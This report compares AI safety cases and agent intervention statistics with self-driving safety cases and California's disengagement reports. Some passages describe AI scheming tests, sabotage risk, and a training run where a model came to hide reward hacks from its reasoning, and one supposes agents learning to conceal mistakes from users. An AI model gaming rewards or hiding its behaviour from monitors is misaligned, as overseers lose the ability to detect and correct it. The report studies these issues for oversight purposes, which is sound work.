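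Anthropic has published the most about safety cases of any frontier developer. In 2024, AISI noted that the company's policy included "affirmative cases" in its plans for models more advanced than those of the time. Later that year, Anthropic published three sketches of how parts of such a case might look. The sketches were about a hypothetical future model, so they could not justify releasing a real one.

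In 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report that was much closer to a safety case. It assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning its models acting against the company or its users. The report went through several ways that sabotage could lead to catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely because the models lacked the ability, would be caught by safeguards, or were unlikely to try. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

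Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports since it changed its policy in February 2026. The reports describe the models' capabilities, how the models might cause a catastrophe, the safeguards in place, and the company's judgement of the remaining risk. The first report was 104 pages long and organised by type of catastrophe. It had no section explaining which risks it left out and why, which UL 4600 requires.

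A risk report informs Anthropic's decision to release a model, but no finding in it automatically stops the release. Outside evaluators, including METR, have reviewed some of the reports and can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, but they can't block a release.

**Google DeepMind** makes the firmest promise. Its 2024 framework listed a "safety case with red team validation" as one level of protection. The versions it published in 2025 require a safety case for any model that reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, and the company may make the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. Google DeepMind later extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. However, the reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model, and the public cannot read the full case.

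Google DeepMind researchers have also published parts of an inability argument. In 2025 they tested whether models could act stealthily and understand their own situation well enough to scheme, meaning to pursue their own aims while hiding them. They argued that the models of the time could not. This evidence is useful but supports only one part of a safety case.

**OpenAI** uses different terms. Its 2025 framework requires a report on a model's capabilities and, if the model reaches a threshold, another on its safeguards. The safeguards report covers much of what a safety case would contain. It must identify the protections against each way the model could cause severe harm, give evidence that those protections work, and assess the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. OpenAI publishes a summary in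 the system card.

OpenAI has made a similar argument in some of its research without using the safety case format. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats this as an implicit claim that the method reduced a risk. A safety case would also have to explain why the remaining rate was acceptable and whether the result would hold outside the tests.

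Anthropic's sabotage report comes closest to meeting Buhl and colleagues' requirement for a full safety case, though it covers only one kind of risk. Google DeepMind's internal documents may meet the requirement, but outsiders can't tell. Waymo and Aurora also keep their complete safety cases private. The larger difference between the two industries is that California's DMV can ask Waymo for more evidence and refuse it a permit.

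### The criticism from York

In that critique, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue that AI researchers have justified safety cases by pointing to nuclear power and aviation while leaving out much of what those industries do. If the methods differ, the older industries' experience is not a good reason to trust the resulting safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that frontier safety cases begin too late. Aviation engineers build the safety argument alongside the aircraft, and its design reflects decisions they made to prevent accidents. They don't call a finished engine safe just because it passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues think frontier safety cases mostly argue that testers found nothing unacceptable in a finished model. They would have safety cases also cover earlier decisions, such as whether to remove information about weapons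 from the training data or to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

The researchers they criticise do consider more than a model's release. Clymer and colleagues count a company's internal use of a model as deployment, and they want auditors to keep checking the safety case and withdraw approval if it fails. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer should write a new case once a model has improved by an amount set in advance, such as the gains expected from a year of better tools. But both groups say much more about testing and monitoring a model than about designing it.

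The late start may not matter much for an inability argument. If a model can't help with a cyberattack, a reviewer hardly needs to know how the company trained it. The late start matters more when the developer relies on safeguards or the model's good behaviour, because training can affect whether those hold in situations the tests didn't cover.

Feakins and colleagues also object that developers tend to start from a short list of frightening capabilities. In a conventional safety case, engineers first describe the system and its surroundings, then look systematically for hazards, estimate the risk from each and decide how to reduce it. Skipping that work makes it hard to know what belongs on the list. For example, Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard from the start or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides.

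This criticism is partly right. Goemans and colleagues name two established hazard analysis methods, including the one Clymer and colleagues adapted, that a developer could use to check its list of risks. But they present both as optional and don't carry out an analysis in the template.

Another objection is about the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk from novel cyberattacks. In the diagram, Goemans and colleagues attach evidence directly to this claim, with no argument in between. The text does explain why monitoring, revision and an emergency plan would help, but a plan to respond to new attacks doesn't show that the response will come in time. In their defeaters, Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could outpace monitoring and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product, but they leave both problems unanswered.

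The York paper is less persuasive when it rejects Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators turn some safety case arguments into fixed rules. It argues that safety cases exist to give companies flexibility and that rigid standards defeat this purpose. California's DMV has since combined the two approaches by requiring both a safety case and a minimum number of test miles.

To show what they want instead, Feakins and colleagues drew a short GSN argument with two hazardous events: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They set out controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards. In their example of how to work through the weapons risk, the developer can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds further protection because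 that training is imperfect. Someone must accept the risk that remains, along with side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

The example makes the order of work clear, but its evidence comes from published research on various models, so it doesn't show that any particular model is safe. A developer would still have to find strong enough evidence for its own model.

### A safety case for the whole system

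Habli and other York researchers had already set out a broader alternative in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which they call balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means weighing safety against values such as privacy and fairness, "integrated" means connecting the social and technical parts of the argument, and "grounded" means keeping to established safety practice.

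They divide the argument into layers. The top layer addresses whether using the system is ethically acceptable, including who benefits and who bears the risk. The next layer covers the whole system, such as a hospital service with its staff, software and equipment. The layer below that covers the AI models inside the system, with one argument pattern for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models.

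Habli and colleagues illustrate the connection between layers with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden large changes in the dose of one drug can harm a patient. Clinicians made such changes in 3% of the cases studied, but the original model recommended them in 35%. The engineers reduced the model's figure to 8% by changing its inputs and adding a penalty for sudden changes during training. They had traced a hazard in the hospital back to how they trained the model. Feakins and colleagues find that frontier safety cases lack this kind of tracing.

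A safety case is harder to write for a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes. Habli and colleagues argue that safety always depends on context, but they accept that some capabilities are worrying in any context, such as a model's ability to hide its behaviour during tests. They redraw the argument types of Clymer and colleagues as a pattern in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and use it as the general-purpose layer of their own argument.

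The BIG argument therefore adds to the frontier work. A developer could argue that its model lacks certain dangerous behaviours, and a hospital could use that argument in its own safety case. Habli and colleagues don't provide a finished case for a frontier model, and they call for case studies on real systems. Until somebody writes a finished case, it is hard to know how much work the developer's argument would save the hospital.

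### Would safety cases make developers reason badly?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes a more basic objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He argues that someone whose job is to write a safety case will look for reasons to believe the model is safe. He expects this bias to be worse at an AI company, which would probably carry on even without a good case and would want the document to make it look responsible.

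Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the important evidence on both sides. The reports would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and dangers that can't be ruled out for lack of evidence. Experts with no financial interest in the company would check the report and its redactions, and ideally write the report themselves. Researchers disagree widely about the risks, so he thinks a good collection of evidence would be more useful to them than one company's conclusion.

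He also considers a serious argument against his proposal. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and without that burden a company might benefit from not looking for problems. If the evidence is sparse, a company writing a safety case would conclude that it can't show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop, while a company writing a risk report might conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue.

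Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he doubts that a weak safety case would lead anyone to stop them. He suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report, where outsiders could criticise it, and should say so when it can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

Safety engineers have long had much the same argument. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that military safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety", and recalled that the Nimrod review had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases". The York researchers note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case already requires gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that the one-sided document he fears is a safety case done badly. This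 describes the ideal fairly, but the Nimrod's engineers worked in an industry where the ideal was known, and they still fell short of it.

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog doubted that the name would matter much, since a company reluctant to discuss extreme dangers could leave them out of either document. There is some evidence that writing a safety case can improve a researcher's thinking. Joshua Clymer has said that working on safety cases drew attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use, especially if one misbehaving copy of a model could persuade the others to join it. Even so, Clymer now thinks risk reports are better in the near term, partly because safety cases take more work and would restrict developers more.

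Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge that there is little robust evidence of how well they work as a form of regulation, so neither side can settle the matter by pointing to results. The incentives Greenblatt describes also depend on what happens to the document. If a regulator can reject a weak case, the company has a reason to find its flaws first, but also a reason to hide them. Anthropic's risk reports have the name and some of the contents that Greenblatt prefers, but Anthropic still writes them itself.

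## What did disengagement reports measure, and why did California drop them?

Starting in 2014, California's DMV required companies that tested self-driving cars on the state's roads to report how often automated driving had ended for safety reasons, and it published the results every year. Reporters used the numbers to rank the companies. The DMV had warned against this, and the top-ranked companies also complained about it. In April 2026 the DMV dropped the requirement.

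### What companies had to report

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined what counted as a disengagement. In a car with a test driver, a disengagement occurred when the automated mode switched off because of a detected failure in the technology, or when safe operation required the driver to take "immediate manual control". In a driverless test car, it occurred when the automated mode had to be switched off for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

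A driver who took the wheel to park at the end of a shift therefore had nothing to report. Other takeovers were harder to classify, because the driver had to act before knowing whether safety required it. If a driver braked for a cyclist whom the car might have avoided by itself, two companies could reasonably disagree about whether to count the takeover.

Each company had to file a report with the California DMV by 1 January, covering the twelve months to 30 November. The form, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement*, had one row for each disengagement. The company gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. The company also had to explain the cause in language a non-technical person could follow, and state how many miles each car had driven in automated mode each month. In February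 2020 the DMV revoked the permits of Roadstar.AI and Xmotors.AI for not filing.

These reports left out much of a company's work. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists simulation, private roads, other states and any system below Level 3 as exclusions. The reports also left out cars under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, and its disengagement reports covered none of them. The California Legislature passed AB 3061, which would have required reports for deployed cars as well, but the governor vetoed it.

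### How the reports became a ranking

Anyone could divide a company's miles by its disengagements to get the average distance between disengagements. The table shows this average for Waymo and for Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company.

| Year to November | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 | 35 |
| 2019 | about 13,200 | about 12,200 |
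| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | service closed |

The companies reported the underlying numbers to the DMV themselves. The 2019 averages, for example, come from Waymo's 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles and Cruise's 68 in 831,039 miles, as given in The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*.

*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) called the two companies "the leaders in the clubhouse" and gave their averages to a hundredth of a mile. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic", but also said that only Waymo's and Cruise's numbers suggested real capability. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a research paper, similarly used the reports for 2020 to 2023 as evidence of why the technology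 fails and whether it is improving.

In press releases such as *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*, the California DMV warned readers that the disengagement reports are "not intended to compare one company with another". But the DMV published every company's disengagement count and mileage in the same format, and a warning in a press release was unlikely to stop people from comparing them.

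Companies both promoted the metric and criticized it. In early 2019 Waymo announced on its blog that its average distance between disengagements had improved from 5,600 miles to 11,000. A year later it was still near the top, but it tweeted that the metric "does not provide relevant insights", according to the news report *California's self-driving car companies cover 2.9 million miles in 2019*. Cruise objected too. There is reason to take these objections seriously, even though companies had advertised the number, because Waymo and Cruise led the ranking and had the least to gain from discrediting it.

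The ranking also gave strange results when a company had driven few miles. In 2016, according to figures from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, BMW had one disengagement in 638 miles, while Cruise had 284 in about 10,000 miles. BMW averaged eighteen times as many miles per disengagement as Cruise, but its average was based on a single event, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about 115 miles to 25,000.

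The last annual reports drew on much more data but were still hard to interpret. For the year to November 2025, Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times as many as Waymo. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because although Zoox had only 20 disengagements, even a generous allowance for luck leaves its average at around 39,000 miles, still well above Waymo's. Waymo's average had also fallen by more than a third since 2020, even though it had become the country's leading robotaxi company in that time. Waymo's commercial driving didn't count, so its average covered only the driving it still classed as testing, which may well have included its newest software and most difficult streets.

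### One piece of software, three different averages

Suppose three companies each test identical software for 100,000 miles. In this invented example, a human has to take over once every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban streets and once every 2,000 miles on crowded city-centre streets.

| Company | Quiet miles | City-centre miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 20,000 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 7,143 |
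| B | 20,000 | 80,000 | 1 + 40 = 41 | 2,439 |
| C | 80,000 | 20,000 | 4 + 10 + 36 = 50 | 2,000 |

Company A looks almost three times as good as Company B because it spends more of its time on quiet streets. Company C drives the same streets as Company A, but it tells its drivers to take over whenever a pedestrian steps off the kerb near the car. Company C reports these takeovers, including 36 in which the car would have stopped by itself. It has the worst average of the three, even though its tests are probably safer for pedestrians than Company A's.

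With mileage for each type of street, an outsider could see that Companies A and B have the same software. Both would show one disengagement per 20,000 quiet miles and one per 2,000 city-centre miles. The DMV's data didn't allow this calculation. Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement, but mileage only by vehicle and month. The form also put quiet and crowded streets in a single category, "street".

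Company C's average is harder to correct, because an outsider would need to know what the car would have done if the driver had waited. Companies can estimate this by replaying the event in simulation. But The Robot Report points out that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, so one might omit a takeover that simulation showed was unnecessary, while another might report it.

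### Four mismatches between the data and the claim

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats California's reports as an example of a more general mistake, in which people take data that a regulator collected to monitor companies and use it as if it were designed to compare them. The paper describes four mismatches that can make such a comparison invalid.

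A construct mismatch occurs when the event people count is a poor measure of the quality they care about. Company C's 36 extra takeovers reflect only its instructions to drivers, not the quality of its software. The count can also miss dangerous mistakes, because a mistake that neither the system nor the driver notices in time produces no disengagement.

Even when a takeover was justified, it may be hard to tell how dangerous the situation was. For 2017, Waymo attributed 19 of its 63 disengagements to an "unwanted maneuver", according to The Robot Report. That label could apply to a clumsy lane change or a swerve towards a cyclist.

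An exposure mismatch occurs when people count events without properly counting the opportunities for them. The disengagement reports were better than many sources of safety data in this respect because they included mileage. But miles are a crude measure of opportunity, since a car has far more chances to go wrong in a mile of double-parked vans and cyclists than in a mile of empty road at night.

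The difference between Companies A and B is a domain mismatch. Each company's average is accurate for the streets where it tested, but it is a mistake to assume that the software would perform the same everywhere. Lin and colleagues want people to include the conditions in the claim itself. Someone could check "one disengagement per 20,000 miles on quiet suburban streets" against another company's record, provided both companies published their mileage by type of street.

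The last problem, which Lin and colleagues call a capture mismatch, arises when companies differ in what they record or how they classify it, so that part of the apparent difference in performance comes from the record-keeping. In 2016 Bosch reported 1,442 disengagements in 981 miles, or about three every two miles. BMW averaged more than nine hundred times as many miles per disengagement, and better software is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

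The California DMV added to the uncertainty when it explained the repeal, by describing the old reports as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The text of section 227.50 was narrower, so a company that followed the text would have reported fewer disengagements than one that read the rule as the DMV did.

The capture problem would be hard to solve by relying on outsiders, because the company has the best records of what happened and an interest in how those records look. Lin and colleagues accept that companies will have to be involved, and ask them to disclose their definitions and methods so others can check the results. The researchers haven't tested their proposals on real data. Their most practical advice is to decide on the claim first and then ask what data would support it. The DMV's data could support the claim that Waymo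 reported 174 disengagements in a year of testing, but not the claim that Zoox's cars were three times as safe.

### The cost of a cautious driver

A misleading number does more damage when companies have a reason to improve it. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, argued that the reports were pushing companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places (Jalopnik, *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*). He also said Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other road users. The law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* adds that the metric favoured road testing over simulation, even where simulation would have taught a company more.

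Testing on easy routes mostly wastes a company's time, since its engineers learn less from each mile, but discouraging test drivers from taking over could get someone killed. The drivers are there to catch the software's mistakes, and the safest policy is to take over at the first sign of doubt. Under the ranking, each of those takeovers made the company look worse. A company could improve its average by telling drivers to give the software another half-second to recover, during which a car at 35 mph travels about 8 metres. Vogt's complaint was about the choice of streets, and the danger from reluctant drivers may have remained theoretical, but a regulator would not want to reward a company for discouraging takeovers.

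### What replaced the reports

The DMV originally planned to keep disengagement reports. Its April 2025 draft rules still included them, and it was considering expanding them. The companies collectively opposed this, arguing that drivers often disengage the system for routine or discretionary reasons and that other measures were more closely related to safety. The DMV removed the reports from its revised draft in December 2025, and its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* cited the burden of reporting routine deactivations. The DMV later concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

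Under the 2026 rules, a company reports a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. The company reports these failures every month and gives the time, coordinates and cause of each one.

Companies report immobilisations of driverless cars, which are stops in an active traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report includes how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. For test cars, companies also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts if it exceeds 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows the car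 by at least 3 metres per second (7 mph). Mileage reports are now monthly too. All of these requirements except the braking reports also apply to deployed cars, which closes a large gap in the old system.

The new takeover reports should remove most of Company C's 36 unnecessary disengagements, but they depend even more on the company's judgement. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA (2025), called the new definition "entirely subjective" and possibly worse than the old one, though it did not necessarily oppose the change. The most important unclear cases are those in which the software makes a bad decision but nothing has broken. Of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017, the 13 it attributed to hardware would probably count as system failures today. The 19 unwanted manoeuvres might not, since a car can misjudge one cyclist and drive well for the rest of the day. The DMV's list of possible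 causes includes the actions of other road users, which suggests it wants a broad reading, but the company first decides whether an event counts.

The other measures have gaps too. The DMV limited braking reports to roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more because it didn't want too many reports of harmless braking. But as the SFMTA points out, San Francisco has almost no such roads apart from freeways, so companies will probably report hardly any braking events in the city where they have done most of their driving. Collisions below 35 mph can still easily kill pedestrians.

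A car that eventually moves off by itself does not count as an immobilisation, however long it has been in the way. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Under the new definition, Waymo would have to report only the stops that ended with a person retrieving or driving the car.

### The case for keeping them

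The disengagement reports had faults, but Claims Journal (2020) described them as the only standardised measure of self-driving technology available to the American public. Every company with a testing permit had to file one each year. Consumer Watchdog argued in 2018 that crash and disengagement reports together gave people "a window into the state of self-driving technology", as Automotive Testing Technology International reported.

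The reports were also more useful for following one company than for comparing several. Nuro, which was preparing to supply Uber with robotaxis, averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* treated this as a sign that the cars weren't ready. The figures don't prove that, because Nuro may just have moved its tests to harder streets. But they gave the DMV and the press a good reason to ask Nuro, before the service opened to the public, what had changed.

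Some officials wanted to fix the reports rather than drop them. In *SFCTA Comments to CA DMV Draft AV Regulations* (2025), the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the DMV to track disengagement rates alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilisations, and to collect the data from deployed cars too. It also asked that companies break down their mileage by place, type of road and time of day, and that the DMV publish everything it received. These changes would have shown the difference between Companies A and B, but not the effect of Company C's cautious drivers. The DMV extended mileage reporting to deployed cars but declined San Francisco's request for separate figures for each county and large city, so it still can't compare a company's record in San Francisco with its record in a place where driving is easier.

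The DMV archived disengagement reports after two years and supplied them by email on request, so Tan (2022), in *04 CA DMV Mileage and Disengagement Reports*, put together a separate public collection. In December 2025, San Francisco's transportation agency, the SFMTA, raised concerns that the new system would shift away from the DMV's record of making such data public. It asked to see the templates that define what companies must enter, which it believed the DMV meant to show only to the companies.

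## Do language model developers publish anything like disengagement reports?

Self-driving car companies counted takeovers because California required it. No law or safety framework appears to require a frontier developer to report how often people take over from its AI agents. State AI laws require developers to report serious incidents, but few takeovers would qualify. The EU's AI Act comes a little closer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations. But a company could meet this design requirement without counting takeovers.

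Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures voluntarily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that developers should have to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself, and promises that the company will keep reporting "even without such a requirement". OpenAI's figures on human intervention are part of that reporting.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report

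The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which is mainly about Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A programmer gives Claude Code a task, and it reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes or stops to ask a question, or until the programmer interrupts it. Each stretch of work is called a turn. By default the programmer has to approve every action in advance, but can choose to let Claude Code act without asking.

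Claude Code users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act entirely without approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. These figures cover everyone who signed up after 19 September 2025 and used Claude Code interactively.

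Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic had Claude judge which tasks were hardest and which had succeeded.

Anthropic knows less about the agents its customers build, because it sees their actions one at a time and can't reliably link them into sessions. In a sample of 998,481 actions, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Claude made these judgements too. Anthropic checked some by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

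OpenAI's figures cover tasks that its own research staff gave to coding agents. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them, and used an AI classifier to decide which had succeeded. Over the six months to July 2026, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention. OpenAI counted a task with one small correction the same as a task with twenty.

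Google doesn't appear to have published a rate. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that parts of AI research are becoming automated but "humans remain involved".

Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to list every disengagement. Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to count, when to publish and how to group the results, and outsiders can't examine the individual events.

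### Steering an agent and taking over from it

A test driver who takes the wheel takes over the driving, but someone who interrupts a coding agent usually tells it what to do differently and lets it continue. In one study, researchers asked people who had worked with agents to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that human intervention got 76% of 588 such tasks moving again, mostly because someone supplied missing information or suggested another method. A human took over the work in only 0.7% of the 588 tasks, or about four, so a report that counted only takeovers would have omitted nearly all of these interventions.

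The choice of what to count also makes a large difference. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They also pushed back after 45.7% of turns, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its code didn't work. Counting both gives 50.2%, eleven times the rate for interruptions alone. Unlike a test driver, who can't undo a collision, a programmer can often wait until the agent has finished and then ask for changes.

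The two studies differ on how often the agent stops to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. The programmers in their data were early adopters of a new logging tool, which may explain part of the gap, and the two research teams may also have defined a question differently.

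Many interruptions aren't caused by a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, people were adding technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. But in 7% the person already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds. So at least 19% of the interruptions were like a test driver taking the wheel to park at the end of a shift, which companies in California did not have to report.

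Even when the agent has done something wrong, it may not have done anything dangerous. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that they intervened mainly when an agent strayed from the task's purpose, scope or direction. An agent that tidies up a file nobody asked it to touch might get more interruptions than one that quietly introduces a security flaw.

### Interruptions per session, per action or per hour

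An intervention count also needs a measure of exposure. For cars, this is miles driven. For agents, there are several candidates, and which agent looks better can depend on the measure used.

The SWE-chat data contains about 229,000 user prompts, each of which starts a turn, and 2 million agent actions. If users interrupted every kind of agent as often as they interrupted Claude Code, a rough estimate is 10,300 interruptions. That is 0.57 per session or one for every 194 actions, and the second figure sounds much more reassuring even though both describe the same events.

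In this invented example, two agents each complete 1,000 sessions:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Hours of running time | 100 | 200 |
| Interruptions | 200 | 600 |
| Interruptions per session | **0.2** | 0.6 |
| Interruptions per 1,000 actions | 10 | **3** |
| Interruptions per hour | **2** | 3 |

The better result in each comparison is in bold. Agent A has fewer interruptions per session, but Agent B takes ten times as many actions per session and has fewer interruptions per action. Agent A also has fewer interruptions per hour, largely because Agent B is faster. If an agent sped up and nothing else changed, its interruptions per action would stay the same and its interruptions per hour would rise.

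"Hour of work" could also mean the time a person would have needed. Suppose a skilled programmer would have taken 200 hours to do all of Agent A's work and 2,000 to do Agent B's. Agent A then has one interruption per hour of human work and Agent B has 0.3, so Agent B does better again.

Sessions are a poor basis for comparing agents because one may last a minute and another all day. Counting actions can also be unfair, because if one agent edits ten files with a single command and another uses ten commands, the first agent's developer gets a worse rate for the same work. Human working time is probably the fairest of these measures, especially if the developer reports short and long tasks separately, as OpenAI does. California never collected the equivalent for cars, which would have been mileage by type of street. However, the measure depends on an estimate of how long a person would have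 taken, and for now the developer makes that estimate.

None of these measures records whether anyone was watching. A safety driver in a test car is ready to intervene for every mile, but a programmer may start an agent and leave. The agent's interruption rate then improves because it includes actions and hours when nobody could interrupt it. A fair comparison would count only supervised work, or at least separate it from the rest. Developers could probably collect some of this data for their own products. Anthropic already knows which sessions run without approval, and it reported in a later study that people spend an average of 20 hours a week using Claude Code.

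### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic found that people interrupt Claude Code more often as they gain experience with it, and its explanation is that they supervise it differently. New users tend to check each action before approving it, so they can reject a bad one without interrupting anything. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see something going wrong. If this explanation is right, the rising interruption rate doesn't mean that the agent is getting worse.

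Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may know better when they need to step in. SWE-chat provides some support for this. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to submit a finished plan for the user's approval, though such submissions made up only 0.1% of all actions. In those cases, users redirected the agent at a good time, before it had changed any code.

There are other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input with any agent, and that Claude Code's default settings push newcomers towards approving every action. People who use the tool 750 times may also differ from those who try it ten times and give up. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare users with different levels of experience on similar tasks.

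A falling intervention rate is just as hard to interpret. The drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions among Anthropic's staff looks like an improvement because the success rate on hard tasks rose over the same period. Without the second figure, the drop could equally have meant that people had stopped checking. Baumann and colleagues found signs of this problem in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code. Programmers kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote code alongside it, but the code they committed had about three times as many new security flaws per line. The researchers caution that the programmers may have kept more of the code because they looked at it less closely.

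For this reason, Anthropic's advice to policymakers is sensible, even though it also suits the company. Anthropic argues against requiring a human to approve every action, and says the focus should be on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. A cap on the interruption rate would have a similar flaw, because a company could comply by making its users less attentive.

### Penalising the visible signal

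Google has published an example of what can happen when training discourages a visible sign of a problem. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for shortcuts such as reward hacks, which earn a high score in training without properly doing the task.

Google's researchers analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes this as an accident and cites the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The safety report gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

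Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacks became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

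The parallel with disengagement counts is an inference, and it has limits. Training changed the model's behaviour directly, whereas a public ranking can only give a company's managers a reason to change theirs. Nobody has shown that California's companies told drivers to tolerate danger, either. But in both cases, a count of visible events stops being informative once someone has an incentive to reduce it without fixing the underlying problem.

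A developer ranked on interruptions could reduce them by training its agent to ask fewer questions or by showing users less of what the agent is doing. If the developer penalized interruptions in training, the result could be closer to Google's. The agent might learn to avoid whatever users notice, including some real mistakes, and get better at making mistakes they miss.

### Never taken up

Researchers have proposed other ways to report on human oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) sets out 14 metrics for AI companies that use AI in their own research, none of which counts human takeovers. The closest is the share of AI-produced work later found to have defects, broken down by how much oversight it received. This could reveal problems that an intervention rate would miss, because it includes defects that nobody noticed at the time. Another of the 14 metrics is a list of the actions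 that AI systems may take without human approval.

Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest thing in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reporting to a measure of whether staff understand what their agents produce. They don't think it is close enough, because it counts a researcher who reads the code and finds an error the same as one who sees a failed test and tells the agent to try again. Neither company has said what rate would make it slow down. Bodkin and colleagues propose a check that no developer has yet tried, in which independent auditors would question the responsible staff, who would have to answer without AI, and halt the work if nobody could explain it.

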